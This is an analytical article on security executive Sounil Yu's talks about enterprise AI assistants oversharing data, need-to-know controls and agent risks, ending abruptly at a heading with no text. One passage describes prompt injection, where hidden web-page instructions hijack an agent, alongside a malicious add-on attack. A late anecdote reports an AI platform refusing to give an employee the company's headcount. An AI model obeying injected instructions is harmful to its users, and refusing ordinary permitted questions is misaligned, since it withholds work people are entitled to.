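# Sounil Yu's talks and podcast interviews on enterprise AI security

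## Who Sounil Yu is and where he has spoken about AI

Sounil Yu is an American security executive, author and conference speaker. He created the Cyber Defense Matrix, a chart that security teams use to sort their tools, and co-founded Knostic, a company that sells controls on what AI assistants tell employees. Since early 2024 he has argued, at conferences and on podcasts, that companies adopting these assistants rely on the wrong kind of protection. The companies restrict who may open each file, but the assistant composes new answers from many files at once. Yu wants companies to limit those answers to what each employee's job requires, a principle called need-to-know.

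### Career

Yu worked in computer security for nearly three decades before he took up AI. According to *Sounil Yu*, his contributor profile on the security news site Dark Reading, his employers included the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, where he advised large companies and government agencies, and Bank of America, where he was chief security scientist. At the bank he led a team whose job was partly to disagree with accepted practice. George Mason University's National Security Institute, where he is a fellow, calls this a "challenge function" and says its results include both of his best-known frameworks.

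After leaving the bank, he worked at YL Ventures, an investment firm, where he helped would-be founders test their ideas. He then became chief information security officer (CISO) and head of research at JupiterOne, which sells software that tracks a company's computers, accounts and cloud services. He still held that post in November 2022, when he appeared on a panel about the prosecution of Uber's former security chief, according to *Podcasts about sounil yu*, Ivy.fm's index of podcast episodes.

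The Org's *Sounil Yu*, a profile on a site that publishes company organisation charts, dates his work at Knostic from October 2023. That fits Knostic's 2024 announcement of its first contest final, signed by Yu's co-founder, Gadi Evron. In it, Knostic said it was five months old and promised a general release of its product by the end of that year's second quarter. The announcement must therefore date from the first half of 2024, and the founding from between about August 2023 and January 2024.

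His title varies between sources. Slides from February 2024 call him "Founder/Chief AI Safety Officer". The contest announcement calls him chief technology officer (CTO), and podcast hosts used the same title until at least May 2025. A conference programme from August 2025 lists him as Chief AI Safety Officer again, but a week after the talk the company's blog called him Chief AI Officer. So does his speaker page at RSAC, which runs the RSA Conference, a large annual security gathering in San Francisco. The titles are too inconsistent to show when, or whether, his duties changed.

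Yu has a direct commercial interest in arguing that file permissions cannot contain an AI assistant, because Knostic gains customers if companies agree.

### The matrix and the triad

The Cyber Defense Matrix is a five-by-five grid. The rows list what a company has to defend (devices, applications, networks, data and users), and the columns list the functions of defense (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), which Yu took from the cybersecurity framework of the US standards agency NIST. A security team writes each of its products into the cells it covers, then looks for empty cells, which are gaps, and crowded ones, where the company may be paying twice for the same thing.

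The DIE triad is three aims for designing computer systems: distributed, immutable and ephemeral. A distributed system runs in many places and survives the loss of one. An immutable system never changes after launch, so engineers replace a damaged copy instead of repairing it. An ephemeral system lasts so briefly that an intruder soon loses access. Yu proposed the triad in *New Paradigms for the Next Era of Security*, a conference session from the start of the 2020s, as a successor to the older trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which he thought would fail against attacks that leave nothing to recover.

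Both frameworks are older than ChatGPT, and neither is about AI. Yu uses them in his AI talks, where he treats established models as a way to find risks that nobody has yet listed.

### How an enterprise AI assistant answers a question

Most of what Yu says about AI in companies is about enterprise AI assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Glean. These products combine a large language model (LLM) with a search engine over the company's own files and messages. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a request.

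Suppose a sales representative asks such an assistant when a new product will ship. The LLM's training text contains nothing about last Tuesday's planning meeting, so the assistant first searches an index of the company's documents, emails and chats for relevant passages. This step is called retrieval. The search applies the representative's access permissions, which determine the files, folders and sites they can open. If the representative can't open the planning team's folder, the search should return nothing from it. If someone once shared the folder with the whole company, the search can return its passages even if the representative has never heard of the folder.

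The assistant then combines the question and the passages it has found into one block of text and sends it to the LLM. The LLM writes the reply, perhaps taking a date from a slide, a reason for the delay from an email and a customer's name from meeting notes. It has no separate list of who may learn what, so it can use anything that was retrieved.

The permission check applies to files, but the employee receives a statement that may draw on several of them. Employees also no longer need to know that a document exists and roughly where it is, because they can search by asking a question in ordinary English. In a 2024 talk for KuppingerCole, a European technology analyst firm, Yu compared the effect to a flat network, which has no internal barriers, so anyone who gets in can reach every machine. He acknowledged that project updates and meeting notes become much quicker to find, but worried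 that harmful material also becomes reachable, a problem he and his company call oversharing.

### Talks, interviews and webcasts

Yu's earliest dated appearance on AI was in February 2024, when he was already at Knostic. He spoke at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications; the day comes from the slide file's URL. His presentation, *The Limits of Data Security in the Age of LLMs*, set out in a few short slides the case he has made ever since.

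The RSA Conference, where Yu had been a regular speaker, adds little to the record of his talks on AI. His speaker page, RSAC's *Sounil Yu*, lists six sessions from February 2017 to August 2022. The list is incomplete, because *Reflections on RSAC 2025* (Glendening and Kakolowski, 2025) mentions a workshop on the Cyber Defense Matrix that he ran at the 2025 conference with Bryson Bort, one of Knostic's angel investors. It does not describe the workshop as a session on AI.

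After the KuppingerCole talk, his fullest conference talk on AI was at BSides Las Vegas, a community-run security conference. In the abstract for *Mental Models to Anticipate the Next Stages of the AI and Cybersecurity*, Yu (2025) named nine models he planned to use, including his own matrix and triad, and promised discoveries from combining them. He has also given a keynote that compares generative AI to a baby, a theme Knostic covered on its blog in June 2025.

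The table puts conference sessions first, then interviews, then promotional formats. The dates and running times of the first four podcasts come from Ivy.fm.

| Date | Venue | Format | Subject | Recording or transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2024 | International Telecommunication Union workshop | Conference session | Why controls on data fail with LLMs | Slides |
| 2024 | KuppingerCole conference | Conference session | Four mental models for AI risk | Full transcript |
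| 5 August 2025 | BSides Las Vegas | Conference session, 45 minutes | Mental models for AI and cybersecurity | Abstract; summary by Knostic |
| 9 August 2024 | Enterprise Security Weekly, episode 371 | Podcast interview, 35 minutes | Knostic and its win at Black Hat | Recording |
| 3 February 2025 | Resilient Cyber | Podcast interview, 27 minutes | Need-to-know for LLMs; the Chinese AI company DeepSeek; US and EU regulation | Recording |
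| 13 March 2025 | Paul's Security Weekly, episode 865 | Podcast interview, opening a two-hour programme | Leaks through enterprise AI search | Recording |
| 28 April 2025 | CISO Tradecraft, episode 230 | Podcast interview, 45 minutes | Microsoft 365 Copilot and oversharing | Recording and transcript |
| 28 May 2025 | Security You Should Know | Sponsored podcast episode, 17 minutes | Knostic's product | Recording |
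| Undated | SANS Institute | Webcast about a vendor's product | Knostic's approach to access control | Announcement |

The table omits two other podcasts because their descriptions do not mention AI. The April 2024 episode of CTRLPhreaks is about the words "safety" and "security", and the March 2025 episode of Adventures of Alice & Bob is about Yu's career.

Speakers can expect more resistance in some formats than in others. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Security You Should Know* explains that in each episode two security leaders ask one vendor what its product does, what it does not do and how the pricing works. Knostic sponsored Yu's episode, in which he was questioned by Ross Young, CISO-in-residence at the investment firm Team8, and David Cross, CISO of the software company Atlassian. The invitation to the webcast at SANS, a large provider of security training,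 used promotional language, saying viewers would learn how Knostic "is redefining access and identity management for the AI era".

The ordinary interviews are harder to classify as promotional or independent. The episode notes for Paul's Security Weekly say that Knostic's product safeguards company data "without slowing down innovation" and link to the company's site. The notes for CISO Tradecraft link to a page where listeners can request a product brief. Neither set of notes names Knostic as a sponsor. Both shows still seem to be friendly settings, so the interviews are useful for learning what Yu thinks but are weak evidence that he is right.

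The KuppingerCole transcript is the best single source for Yu's reasoning because it gives his argument at length and in his own words. He never names his company in it, but he does call for "knowledge-centric controls", the category of product that Knostic sells. The fullest account of his BSides Las Vegas talk is secondhand and comes from inside the company. Goldberg summarised the talk for the Knostic blog in *How Mental Models are Transforming AI Chaos into Clarity*, which ends by offering a free download.

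### Startup contests

Knostic has also reached the final of three contests for young security companies. In each, it pitched to judges on stage at a major conference, which differs from giving a talk that a programme committee picked for its content.

The first was Launch Pad, at the 2024 RSA Conference, where Knostic was one of three finalists and presented to a panel of venture capitalists. In July 2024 it became one of four finalists in the Startup Spotlight at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. SC Media's *Interviewing Black Hat Startup Spotlight Winner, Knostic* dates its win to 6 August; the interview, for Enterprise Security Weekly, followed three days later. In April 2025 Knostic announced that it was one of ten finalists in the RSA Conference's Innovation Sandbox, along with a further $5 million of investment. Its list of company news does not include a win there.

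A month before that last announcement, Knostic had reported raising $11 million. Four of the podcast appearances in the table fall between February and May 2025, when the company was announcing new funding and competing for attention at the RSA Conference.

Judges in such contests consider how many buyers have the problem a young company addresses, whether those buyers will pay, and whether the founders can build a solution before someone else does. Knostic's Launch Pad announcement cited ten design partners (companies that advise on a product during its development), more than $20 million in possible sales and $3.3 million in early funding. Two customers were testing the product, which was not yet on general sale.

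A win on that basis is fair evidence that investors and security professionals think the problem is real and the team credible. It doesn't show how often the software blocks answers it should block, or how often it blocks answers an employee needs. Measuring this requires a test on a company's own files, with people who know what each employee should see, and a few minutes on stage is too short for that.

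## Using older models to anticipate the risks of AI

Yu argues that companies can foresee many of the risks of AI without studying the technology from scratch, by starting with a mental model (a simplified picture of how something works) that people already use for other problems. They use the model to identify where trouble tends to arise, then look for the same kind of trouble in their AI systems and check whether the usual remedy still works. Yu presents this as a method for non-specialists. He told audiences in 2023 and 2024 that he was no expert on AI and had only just got past "Mount Stupid", a joking name for the point where a little knowledge makes people most confident.

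### The "AI baby" keynote

Yu gave a 45-minute keynote based on this argument on 20 April 2024 at Sp4rkCon, Walmart's security conference. According to the two-sentence abstract in Walmart's listing, *What to Expect When You are Expecting your AI Baby* (2024), many people are scrambling to use generative AI without being aware of the risks, and "various mental models" can help them anticipate, govern and reduce those risks. The abstract does not name the models.

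Techstrong TV's *What to Expect When You're Expecting a GenAI Baby* (2024), a video page dated 19 July and labelled "RSAC Virtual 2024", has the same abstract word for word. Yu gave the keynote again on 31 March 2025, at the SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit in Denver. The agenda (SANS Institute, 2025) lists it at 30 minutes, followed by a 25-minute conversation with Rob T. Lee, SANS's chief of research. That afternoon Yu taught a two-hour workshop on using and securing LLMs. The only documented differences between the versions are the shorter slot and the change from "AI" to "GenAI" in the title.

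### Four models and their controls

Yu explained the method at length in his 2024 talk at KuppingerCole, using four models that may not be the ones he used in the keynote. He began with the DIKW pyramid, which ranks data, information, knowledge and wisdom and underlies his account of oversharing. From it he drew the general rule that companies can keep the roles and procedures they developed for older problems, but the old technical controls fail.

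He then turned to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. Yu said that most AI systems have the flaws of System 1: they are biased, overconfident and unable to explain themselves. He recommended Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* as a catalogue of AI risks, with a System 2 check for each. The comparison is a useful reminder to look for overconfident answers, but similar flaws can have different causes, so a check that makes a person slow down and think again may not help an LLM. Yu described LLMs as based on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, but they learn first and mostly by predicting the next word in a text.

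Yu expected more advanced systems to simulate outcomes before choosing, as people do in System 2 thinking. He said too much simulation leads to anxiety and post-traumatic stress in people. He did not say what the equivalent would be in a machine, and moved on to ways of controlling its decisions.

Yu used the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making against an opponent, to think about the risks of AI. He wanted companies to use AI mainly to orient, which means making sense of what they have observed, and to some extent to suggest options for a decision. He wanted them to treat acting separately, as a matter of automation. It becomes dangerous when a company joins all four steps and lets the system run through them without stopping.

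He matched the controls to how much of the loop a company automates:

- If the machine goes straight from observing to acting, people need a way to stop it quickly and reverse what it has done. Yu's example was a security system that blocks whatever appears on a list of threats, and blocks the entire internet when a bad entry tells it to.
- If the machine also interprets what it observes, the company should validate its assumptions, document its processes and retest the system after changes.
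- If the machine makes the decisions as well, a particular person should be accountable for them.

The last model was Ron Westrum's typology of organisations, in which pathological organisations hide information, bureaucratic ones tolerate new ideas but slow everything down, and generative ones share what they know. Yu used the three types as roles for AI systems. A generative system earns money, a bureaucratic system slows the generative one down so that people can intervene, and a pathological system can shut the generative one off. He thought a startup might lean towards the generative kind, and an operator of critical infrastructure towards the other two.

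A year earlier, in his 2023 talk for KuppingerCole, Yu had used the same typology to make nearly the opposite point. He described the generative company as the one where everybody wants to work, and saw the threat to it in executives whose power depends on hoarding knowledge. The typology can support both this warning about too little sharing and his 2024 warning about too little restraint, so it can help organise a discussion but predicts very little.

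### Comparisons with earlier technology shifts

In the 2023 talk, Yu also made his most detailed comparison between AI and earlier changes in technology. He assigned each decade to one function of the NIST cybersecurity framework. In the 1980s, companies bought cheap computers and had to identify what they owned. Viruses made protection the main problem of the 1990s, and large volumes of activity logs made detection the main problem of the 2000s. Widespread breaches forced companies to focus on response in the 2010s and recovery in the 2020s. Recovery was the framework's last function, so Yu forecast that cybersecurity would become "irrelevant" in the 2030s and that AI safety would replace it as the main concern.

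This is a weak basis for a forecast. Yu fitted the first four decades to the framework after they had ended, and the framework had five functions because NIST chose to divide the work that way. NIST added a sixth function, govern, in 2024. Yu already knew of it in 2023 and told the audience that it didn't count.

His comparisons with familiar jobs give companies more to act on. He said that a security team that forbids employees to put any intellectual property into an AI tool is useless, as a chief financial officer who banned all spending would be. He suggested setting thresholds, as companies do for petty cash, so that employees would need a review to share the entire codebase but not a short piece of code. He played down the fear that an LLM would repeat one company's secrets to another, saying that LLMs "generate, they don't commemorate". That was too strong, because LLMs can reproduce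 passages of their training text word for word. He was more accurate in saying that what an employee types into a chatbot does not automatically become part of the model, although some providers train on their users' conversations.

Yu also compared security teams to aircraft engineers, who keep planes from crashing but leave defense against enemy missiles to the government. He argued that most of what security teams do is safety work of this kind, so they are well placed to take on AI safety.

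Yu returned to the theme on the podcast Modern Cyber. According to the host's episode notes, *Sounil Yu of Knostic on AI* (Snyder, 2024), he drew parallels between the adoption of AI and previous technological shifts, and stressed the need for new frameworks to keep knowledge secure and private. The notes do not list the shifts.

### Attackers, defenders and regulation

In 2023 Yu sorted attackers' expected uses of AI into old problems and new ones. The old problems were more convincing phishing emails and more malware, which he thought called for defences companies already had, such as staff training and malware detection. The new problems were deepfakes and the faster discovery of software vulnerabilities. He forecast "lots more zero days" (flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists) within six months to a year.

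Yu expected AI to help defenders with both software flaws and deepfakes. Programmers could ask an LLM for code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which rules out a common class of flaws. For deepfakes, he pointed to an industry coalition whose members were building digital stamps into cameras and editing software to show where an image came from and who had changed it. He hoped the same approach would eventually make email easier to authenticate.

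Yu thinks that attackers may benefit from AI first but that defenders will probably gain more in the long run. SANS quoted him to that effect in early March 2026, in Lee's preview of that year's summit. Yu added that avoiding LLMs altogether was the bigger risk, a view that also favours a company whose customers are adopting them. At the summit, Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI had meaningfully increased the capabilities of 48% of tracked malicious actors between July 2025 and February 2026. This fits the first half of Yu's forecast, but there is no comparable figure for defenders, so it doesn't show who is ahead.

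Yu has discussed regulation at least three times, but the published descriptions list topics, not his opinions. Modern Cyber covered how regulation might shape AI. Resilient Cyber's *The Intersection of AI and Need-to-Know* (2025), the notes to his February interview, contrasts American guidance with the European Union's binding requirements. The interview also covered the latest DeepSeek news and its implications for security and for the race between China and the United States. FireTail's *AI Impacts on Cybersecurity in 2025 with Sounil Yu*, a webinar invitation, lists the future of AI regulation and attacks at machine scale as planned topics.

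### AI agents and coding tools

An AI agent answers questions and also takes actions with tools, such as editing files or running code. Yu's 2024 warning about automating the whole OODA loop was already about agents. In the abstract for his August 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, he said he would use the loop to work out which controls agents need. He also planned to find the limits of automation by combining Cynefin, a model that sorts problems from clear to chaotic, with the common division of a company's resources into people, process and technology. The combination was meant to show when a company should buy a tool and when it should pay for skilled help.

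On 19 March 2026, Yu gave a webinar on OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and acts on the user's behalf. Krebs on Security (2026) dates its release to November 2025 and describes rapid adoption. *OpenClaw and Personal AI Assistants* (2026), IANS's announcement of the webinar, presents OpenClaw as an example of a wider change, in which people far beyond software development now use AI coding assistants and so bring autonomous agents into companies. The webinar was to cover how to find these agents, control their risks and prepare for the next surprise.

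A month later Yu gave a keynote on OpenClaw, "Claw and Order", at the SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit in Arlington, Virginia. In the abstract, he wrote that security teams had spent years building layers of protection and urging people to follow Zero Trust, the principle that no user or device gets access without a check. Millions of people, he wrote, then ignored all this to install an assistant that "actually does things for you". He asked how to design security that people will still use when the next such product arrives. Lee, in his account of the summit, compared the spread of unrecorded AI tools to shadow IT, the software that employees have installed without approval for decades.

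Yu made the remark about "brittle primitives" at the same event. In SANS Institute's *The Summit Confirmed What We Already Knew (But Hoped Wasn't True)*, Lee quotes him as calling AI a magnifying glass, because many of its problems are "the result of brittle primitives that existed well before the LLM craze". Primitives are the basic parts engineers use to build larger systems. Lee doesn't say which primitives Yu meant or in which session he made the remark. SANS Institute's *A Visual Summary of SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit 2026* (2026) lists Yu twice, for his keynote on 20 April and for a panel discussion the next day.

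ClawHavoc, an attack on OpenClaw users reported by VentureBeat, supports the remark. It spread a malicious add-on through OpenClaw's marketplace. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called it the first major supply-chain attack on an ecosystem of AI agents. Attackers had long spread malware the same way through browser extensions and phone apps. The method was more dangerous with an agent because the add-on could use whatever access the user had given the agent.

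Knostic also sells a product for this market, called Kirin. The company says Kirin treats the program in which developers write code as "the new endpoint". Security teams use "endpoint" to mean a laptop or other device they protect. Kirin looks for agents that can take in untrusted material, reach secrets and communicate with the outside world all at once. Like Yu, Knostic applies an older model to a new place, but this is the company's position and not a recorded statement of his. His latest keynote listed in SANS Institute's *Summit Presentations* is "Giving AI Religion", on 3 November 2026.

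### Testing the method on AI agents

The OODA loop helped Yu anticipate one weakness of OpenClaw. In 2024 he said that a system that acts without pausing needs a quick way to stop it. VentureBeat reports that OpenClaw had no switch for shutting down all of a company's copies and no central way to install security fixes. Administrators had to update each copy by hand, and most had not done so. Yu had identified the right control before OpenClaw existed, though the missing switch is not itself evidence of harm.

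Yu's version of the loop missed a different danger. He said that observing was "really not where AI comes in" and concentrated on the step from decision to action. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, applied the same loop to agents and found that the problem starts at observation, because agents cannot trust what they observe. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, an agent that reads the page may treat the instruction as part of its task, and every later step then serves the attacker. The version on the blog Schneier on Security explains that the compromise can persist in the conversation history and in saved responses, and spread to other agents. Stopping one action would leave the hostile text in place.

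Another of Yu's older models does reveal this risk. In 2023 he applied the traditional security rule "never trust user input" to a diagram of a typical LLM application, and nearly every part of the application broke it. The traditional remedy is to keep data separate from instructions, so that a program never runs text that a user has typed. An LLM receives both as one block of text, so companies cannot apply that remedy directly. This fits Yu's view that old models can reveal a risk even when the old technical controls no longer work against it.

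It also shows a difficulty with his method. Someone with nine or more models can usually find one that fits a risk after it has appeared, but forecasting a risk requires choosing the right model beforehand. Yu is aware of part of this problem. He said in 2024 that people need a wide range of models because not all of them work, and in his BSides talk, Goldberg reported, he warned of "model-induced blindness", or relying too much on a single perspective. Using many models makes this blindness less likely, but a company must still decide which warning to act on first.

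Some specialists think agents need a new model altogether. At the 2026 summit, Yotam Perkal, director of security research at Pluto Security, urged companies to treat AI as an operator rather than a tool. In Perkal's view, an agent with knowledge of the business, tools and permission to act is a privileged actor, and a plan written for ordinary software will overlook what it might choose to do. Raghavan and Schneier call for new systems to protect the integrity of agents' inputs, processing and outputs.

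In Lee's preview of the summit, Yu described an LLM as a highly competent individual with criminal, racist and misogynistic tendencies, which treats it more like a person than a tool. Companies have an older model for managing capable people they cannot fully trust. They limit what any one employee can do alone and require a second person to approve important actions. Perkal's operator fits that model fairly well.

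The comparison fails when decisions come too fast for a person to review. Lee, who like Yu favours existing frameworks, pointed out that a person who approves 50 decisions a minute isn't really reviewing any of them. Yu demands that a person be accountable for mistakes, but accountability doesn't give that person more time to prevent them. Lee suggested reserving human approval for the decisions that need it, such as releasing new code, and logging the rest.

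## Why workplace assistants reveal too much

Yu has applied the DIKW pyramid to AI more fully than any of his other older models. He uses it to explain oversharing, in which an assistant reveals to employees things that their jobs give them no reason to know. He and Knostic use the word for two failures. In one, too many people could already open a file, and the assistant makes it easy to find. In the other, an employee had good reason to open every source, but the assistant combines them into a conclusion the employee should not have. A company can fix the first by changing who may open the file, but the second can happen even when every permission is correct.

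### The pyramid and file permissions

The DIKW pyramid ranks content by how much context it carries. In Knostic's *Merging Mental Models Part 4*, the number 32 is data, 32°F is information, "it's freezing" is knowledge, and "wear a jacket" is wisdom. Covington (2024), in *The DIKW Pyramid and the Process of Conducting an Advanced Review*, traces the idea to a 1989 paper by Ackoff and calls it helpful, while accepting that it has legitimate critics.

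In his February 2024 slides, Yu matched each level to a kind of technology, and the first three to a kind of protection:

| Level | Yu's examples | Basis of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Databases, websites | Particular files, data stores and sites |
| Information | Google, SharePoint | Patterns, classifications and tags |
| Knowledge | ChatGPT, Copilot | Need-to-know |
| Wisdom | A human | None given |

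Companies already protect the two lower levels. Administrators decide who may open a folder, and software searches files for patterns such as card numbers or attaches labels such as "confidential". Copilot works one level higher because it gives the employee an explanation drawn from the files. Neither of these protections applies directly to that explanation, so Yu wants a third kind of protection, based on need-to-know.

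Yu seems to have built the case in the same order on the podcast CISO Tradecraft in April 2025. According to Ivy.fm's chapter list, he and the host, G Mark Hardy, first explained Copilot and reached the pyramid after six minutes. They then spent about ten minutes on permissions and oversharing before turning to need-to-know. In their episode notes, *How To Make Your AI Less Chatty*, Hardy and Young credit Copilot with "transformative potential" but warn of significant oversharing risks.

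In his 2024 talk at KuppingerCole, Yu gave Facebook's Graph Search as an example from before LLMs. It let people find what they had in common with their friends, from favourite restaurants to sexual orientation and voting patterns. Yu called this a violation of "knowledge privacy" and said that no technical control on the data could have affected what people inferred.

That goes too far. Graph Search, which Facebook launched in 2013, searched what users had already posted and followed their privacy settings, so someone who hid their interests also hid them from the search. Much of the alarm arose because old posts and "likes" became easy to find, which is closer to the first failure than the second. Yu's point about combinations is stronger, since a search that matched several details at once could expose a person in a way no single detail did.

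The pyramid also separates files from knowledge more sharply than real companies do. Suppose a board memo on SharePoint states that a factory will close in June. That is knowledge, and a file permission protects it, because an assistant that cannot retrieve the memo cannot repeat it. File permissions stop working only when no single file contains the knowledge and the assistant has to piece it together. The pyramid therefore explains the second failure well but the first poorly.

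### A file that too many people can open

Knostic's standard example is a hypothetical intern who asks about sales revenue, expected layoffs or a possible acquisition and gets the same answer as the chief executive (Evron, 2024, *Knostic is RSA Conference Launch Pad Finalist*).

A product such as Copilot searches with the permissions of whoever is asking, so it can use the same source to answer an intern and the chief executive only if both can open it. Suppose a personnel manager saves a list of planned layoffs on a SharePoint site. Five colleagues need it, but the manager is in a hurry and shares it with "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that covers the whole staff. Nobody else opens the list for a year because nobody else knows it exists.

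Then the intern asks the assistant whether any layoffs are coming. The search finds the layoff list, which the intern has permission to open, and the LLM summarizes it, including names and dates. If the chief executive asked the same question, the assistant would find the same list and write much the same summary.

The permission check followed the manager's settings. The manager had made the mistake a year before the intern asked, and the assistant exposed it. SC Media's *AI Is Oversharing and Leaking Data*, the notes to Yu's March 2025 interview on Paul's Security Weekly, similarly warns that AI search tools "accelerate the discovery of improperly secured sensitive files". An SC Media announcement for one of Yu's webinars lists personnel data, patient records and layoff plans among the things Copilot might expose, and offers companies an assessment of their "over-permissioned access".

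Evron blamed the assistants. "The problem is that these tools just can't keep a secret," he told SecurityWeek, naming Copilot and Glean. In the intern's case, though, the company had already given all its employees access to the secret.

Microsoft accepts that Copilot makes such mistakes more dangerous. In its advice on introducing Copilot, it warns that the product searches all of a company's data almost instantly, so "the old method of security through obscurity doesn't cut it". That method relied on nobody coming across a badly protected file. Because Microsoft sells Copilot, it has little reason to exaggerate the risks, so its warning is stronger support for Yu than anything his own company has published.

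### A conclusion that is in no file

The second failure needs a different example. The one below is an illustration and does not come from Yu.

An accounts clerk can see the finance director's calendar because she arranges approvals, executives' travel bookings because she checks them against their expenses, and outside lawyers' invoices because she pays them. One invoice includes the name "Project Heron", which she doesn't recognize, so she asks the assistant what the project is and which budget it belongs to.

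The assistant retrieves three items. A calendar shows weekly Project Heron meetings with the company's bankers. A travel booking shows that the finance director and the head of legal affairs are going to the city where a competitor has its headquarters. An invoice is for advice on competition law. The assistant replies that the company is probably preparing to merge with the competitor.

The merger plan is in a folder that only the directors and their lawyers can open, and the assistant never searched it, so restricting access to the folder further would make no difference. Hiding the calendar, the bookings or the invoices from the clerk might have prevented the answer, but she needs all three for her work.

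Knostic has published similar examples in Milovanovic's *AI Discretion*, which draws on an interview Yu gave to another podcast, whose hosts asked him whether a machine can have discretion. The episode appears to be *Can We Teach Machines Discretion?* from Down the Security Rabbithole Podcast, although Milovanovic gives it a different title and dates it to 13 March 2025. In Milovanovic's account, an assistant might reveal a merger by connecting meeting schedules with budget changes, or reveal layoffs by connecting frequent personnel meetings, smaller equipment orders and new floor plans. Milovanovic does not make clear which of these examples are Yu's.

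Milovanovic also describes an assistant that finds layoff plans in a SharePoint folder the employee can open, and treats this as the same problem. It is the intern's problem again, and changing the folder's permissions would solve it.

Copilot has access to the mix of material needed for the clerk's case. Microsoft describes a "shared intelligence layer" that lets Copilot and AI agents reason over a company's chats, meetings, emails, documents and presentations, and presents it as a way to get more relevant answers. The ability to explain a late delivery by connecting a meeting to an email also lets an assistant guess at a merger from a meeting and an invoice.

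For such a guess to be right, the search has to return all three items, which is more likely if the employee asks a pointed question. The LLM also has to interpret them correctly. The lawyers might be working on a complaint against the competitor, and the trip might be for a trade fair. A wrong guess can still do damage if the employee repeats it, but she would be spreading a rumour rather than leaking a secret.

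People could make such deductions before LLMs. Database specialists have studied the "inference problem" for decades, in which a user combines the answers to several permitted questions to work out something the system would have refused to reveal. An attentive clerk could have guessed at the merger from the same three items. The assistant can connect those items for every employee who asks, so employees don't have to notice the relationship themselves.

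### The objection that this is an old permissions problem

Many people who work on access control think companies should deal with oversharing by cleaning up their permissions. NHI Mgmt Group (2026), summarising a webinar by the software vendor Netwrix, blamed "permission debt", the access that employees have collected over the years and no longer need, rather than "AI capability itself". In a forum post on the same webinar, the group added that Copilot "inherits whatever entitlement structure already exists", and called for companies to clean up permissions before launching it.

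Consultants at the security firm TrustedSec also treated Copilot as a question of authorisation in an episode of the firm's podcast. They discussed data classification policies and how well data-leak controls work, both of which belong to the lower levels of Yu's pyramid.

Microsoft gives its customers tools for the same job. Its slides on governing Copilot list reports on who can open each site and file, a review of anything shared with "Everyone except external users", and a policy for inactive sites. A setting called restricted content discovery keeps chosen sites out of Copilot's results without changing who can open them.

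Yu replies that these measures make the assistant less useful. He said in 2024 that when companies "fix our permissions" or classify their information, they squeeze the bottom of the pyramid, and the value of the LLM shrinks with it. In his slides from that February, he predicted that the older controls would fail "because of the tradeoff between harm and utility". In March 2025 he told SiliconANGLE that traditional controls only let a company allow or deny access. Security You Should Know's *Stopping AI Oversharing with Knostic* (2025), the notes to an episode that Knostic sponsored, calls the result undersharing, in which employees don't get information that would help them do their jobs.

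This is a good answer when one file contains both information an employee needs and information they should not see. A project plan might include delivery dates the sales team needs and the names of people who will lose their jobs when the project ends. If the company closes the file to the sales team to hide the names, the team also loses the dates. The clerk's case is harder because no single document reveals the merger.

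The reply is much weaker in the intern's case. The intern had no use for the list of layoffs, so the company loses nothing by blocking the intern's access to it. Microsoft expects a clean-up to improve Copilot as well, and its slides list both "higher-quality Copilot responses" and less oversharing as results. That is plausible, because a forgotten site full of old drafts can expose a secret or supply a wrong answer. Yu's trade-off begins to matter once a company has removed the access that nobody needs and has to start removing access that somebody does need.

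Knostic seems to accept part of the objection, since SiliconANGLE reported that it also advises customers on how to adjust their permissions and labels. That advice fits Yu's later remark that many of AI's problems come from "brittle primitives" older than LLMs. It is harder to reconcile with his 2024 talk, in which he called such measures the wrong type of control, applied at the wrong layer.

Netwrix and Microsoft sell tools for managing permissions, and Knostic sells controls on answers, so their agreement on the intern's case is more informative than their disagreement about the remedy.

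*Workplace AI optimises individuals, not organisations* (O'Dea, 2026) offers some independent support for Yu's worry about undersharing. At a conference in Paris, O'Dea asked an expensive AI platform how many people worked for the company. The platform searched the personnel system Workday, a knowledge base and other systems for two minutes and 36 seconds, then replied that she wasn't authorised to know. This is a single anecdote, but a company's headcount is seldom very sensitive. Companies that adopt Yu's remedy could still see such refusals, because a badly chosen rule about answers could cause them just as a badly chosen file permission could.

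### How common the two failures are

Microsoft's warning supports Yu's account of how the first failure happens, but it doesn't show how often it happens. According to Milovanovic, Yu says that oversharing causes 70% of enterprises to stall when they introduce Copilot and other AI tools. Milovanovic does not say how many companies Yu counted, how he chose them or how long a delay has to last to count as a stall. If the figure comes from Knostic's customers, it describes companies that were already worried enough to seek help.

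Even a careful version of that survey would measure pauses, not oversharing. One company may pause because it found its salary list open to all staff, and another because its lawyers read about such a case. A company that never checks may go ahead and overshare every day.

A company can measure its exposure more directly by counting the sensitive files that every employee can open. This count shows how many secrets an assistant could reveal, which may be far more than it does reveal. To count actual disclosures, the company would have to compare each of the assistant's answers with what the employee's job requires.

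The evidence for the second failure is thinner. In its promotional announcement of Yu's webcast, SANS says AI "can infer sensitive insights from benign data". Knostic suggests elsewhere that employees might work out the scope of a confidential project from its staffing or from purchasing trends. An SC Media recording that Knostic sponsored has a chapter on "data chemistry", apparently a name for the same effect. All these sources are linked to Knostic, whose worked examples, like Milovanovic's, describe what an assistant might do.

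This leaves the second failure plausible, since LLMs can combine facts from several documents and Microsoft has built Copilot to use many kinds of material at once. An experiment could help show whether it happens often enough to justify a new kind of control. Researchers could plant traces of an invented merger in a test company's calendars, bookings and invoices, and restrict access to the plan itself. They could then ask volunteers with ordinary accounts to find out what the company was planning, giving half of them the assistant and the other half a normal search engine. The difference between the two groups would show how much the assistant adds to what a curious employee could already work out.

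## Controlling answers by need-to-know

Yu proposes that companies address oversharing by deciding what each employee needs to know and limiting the assistant's answers accordingly. The notice for his SANS webcast describes the change as "not just who has access, but who needs access", and calls part of the method "role-based knowledge segmentation". Knowledge segmentation means dividing what a company knows by topic and role. For instance, a rule about acquisitions would apply to any answer on that subject, whichever files the assistant used.

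### The method step by step

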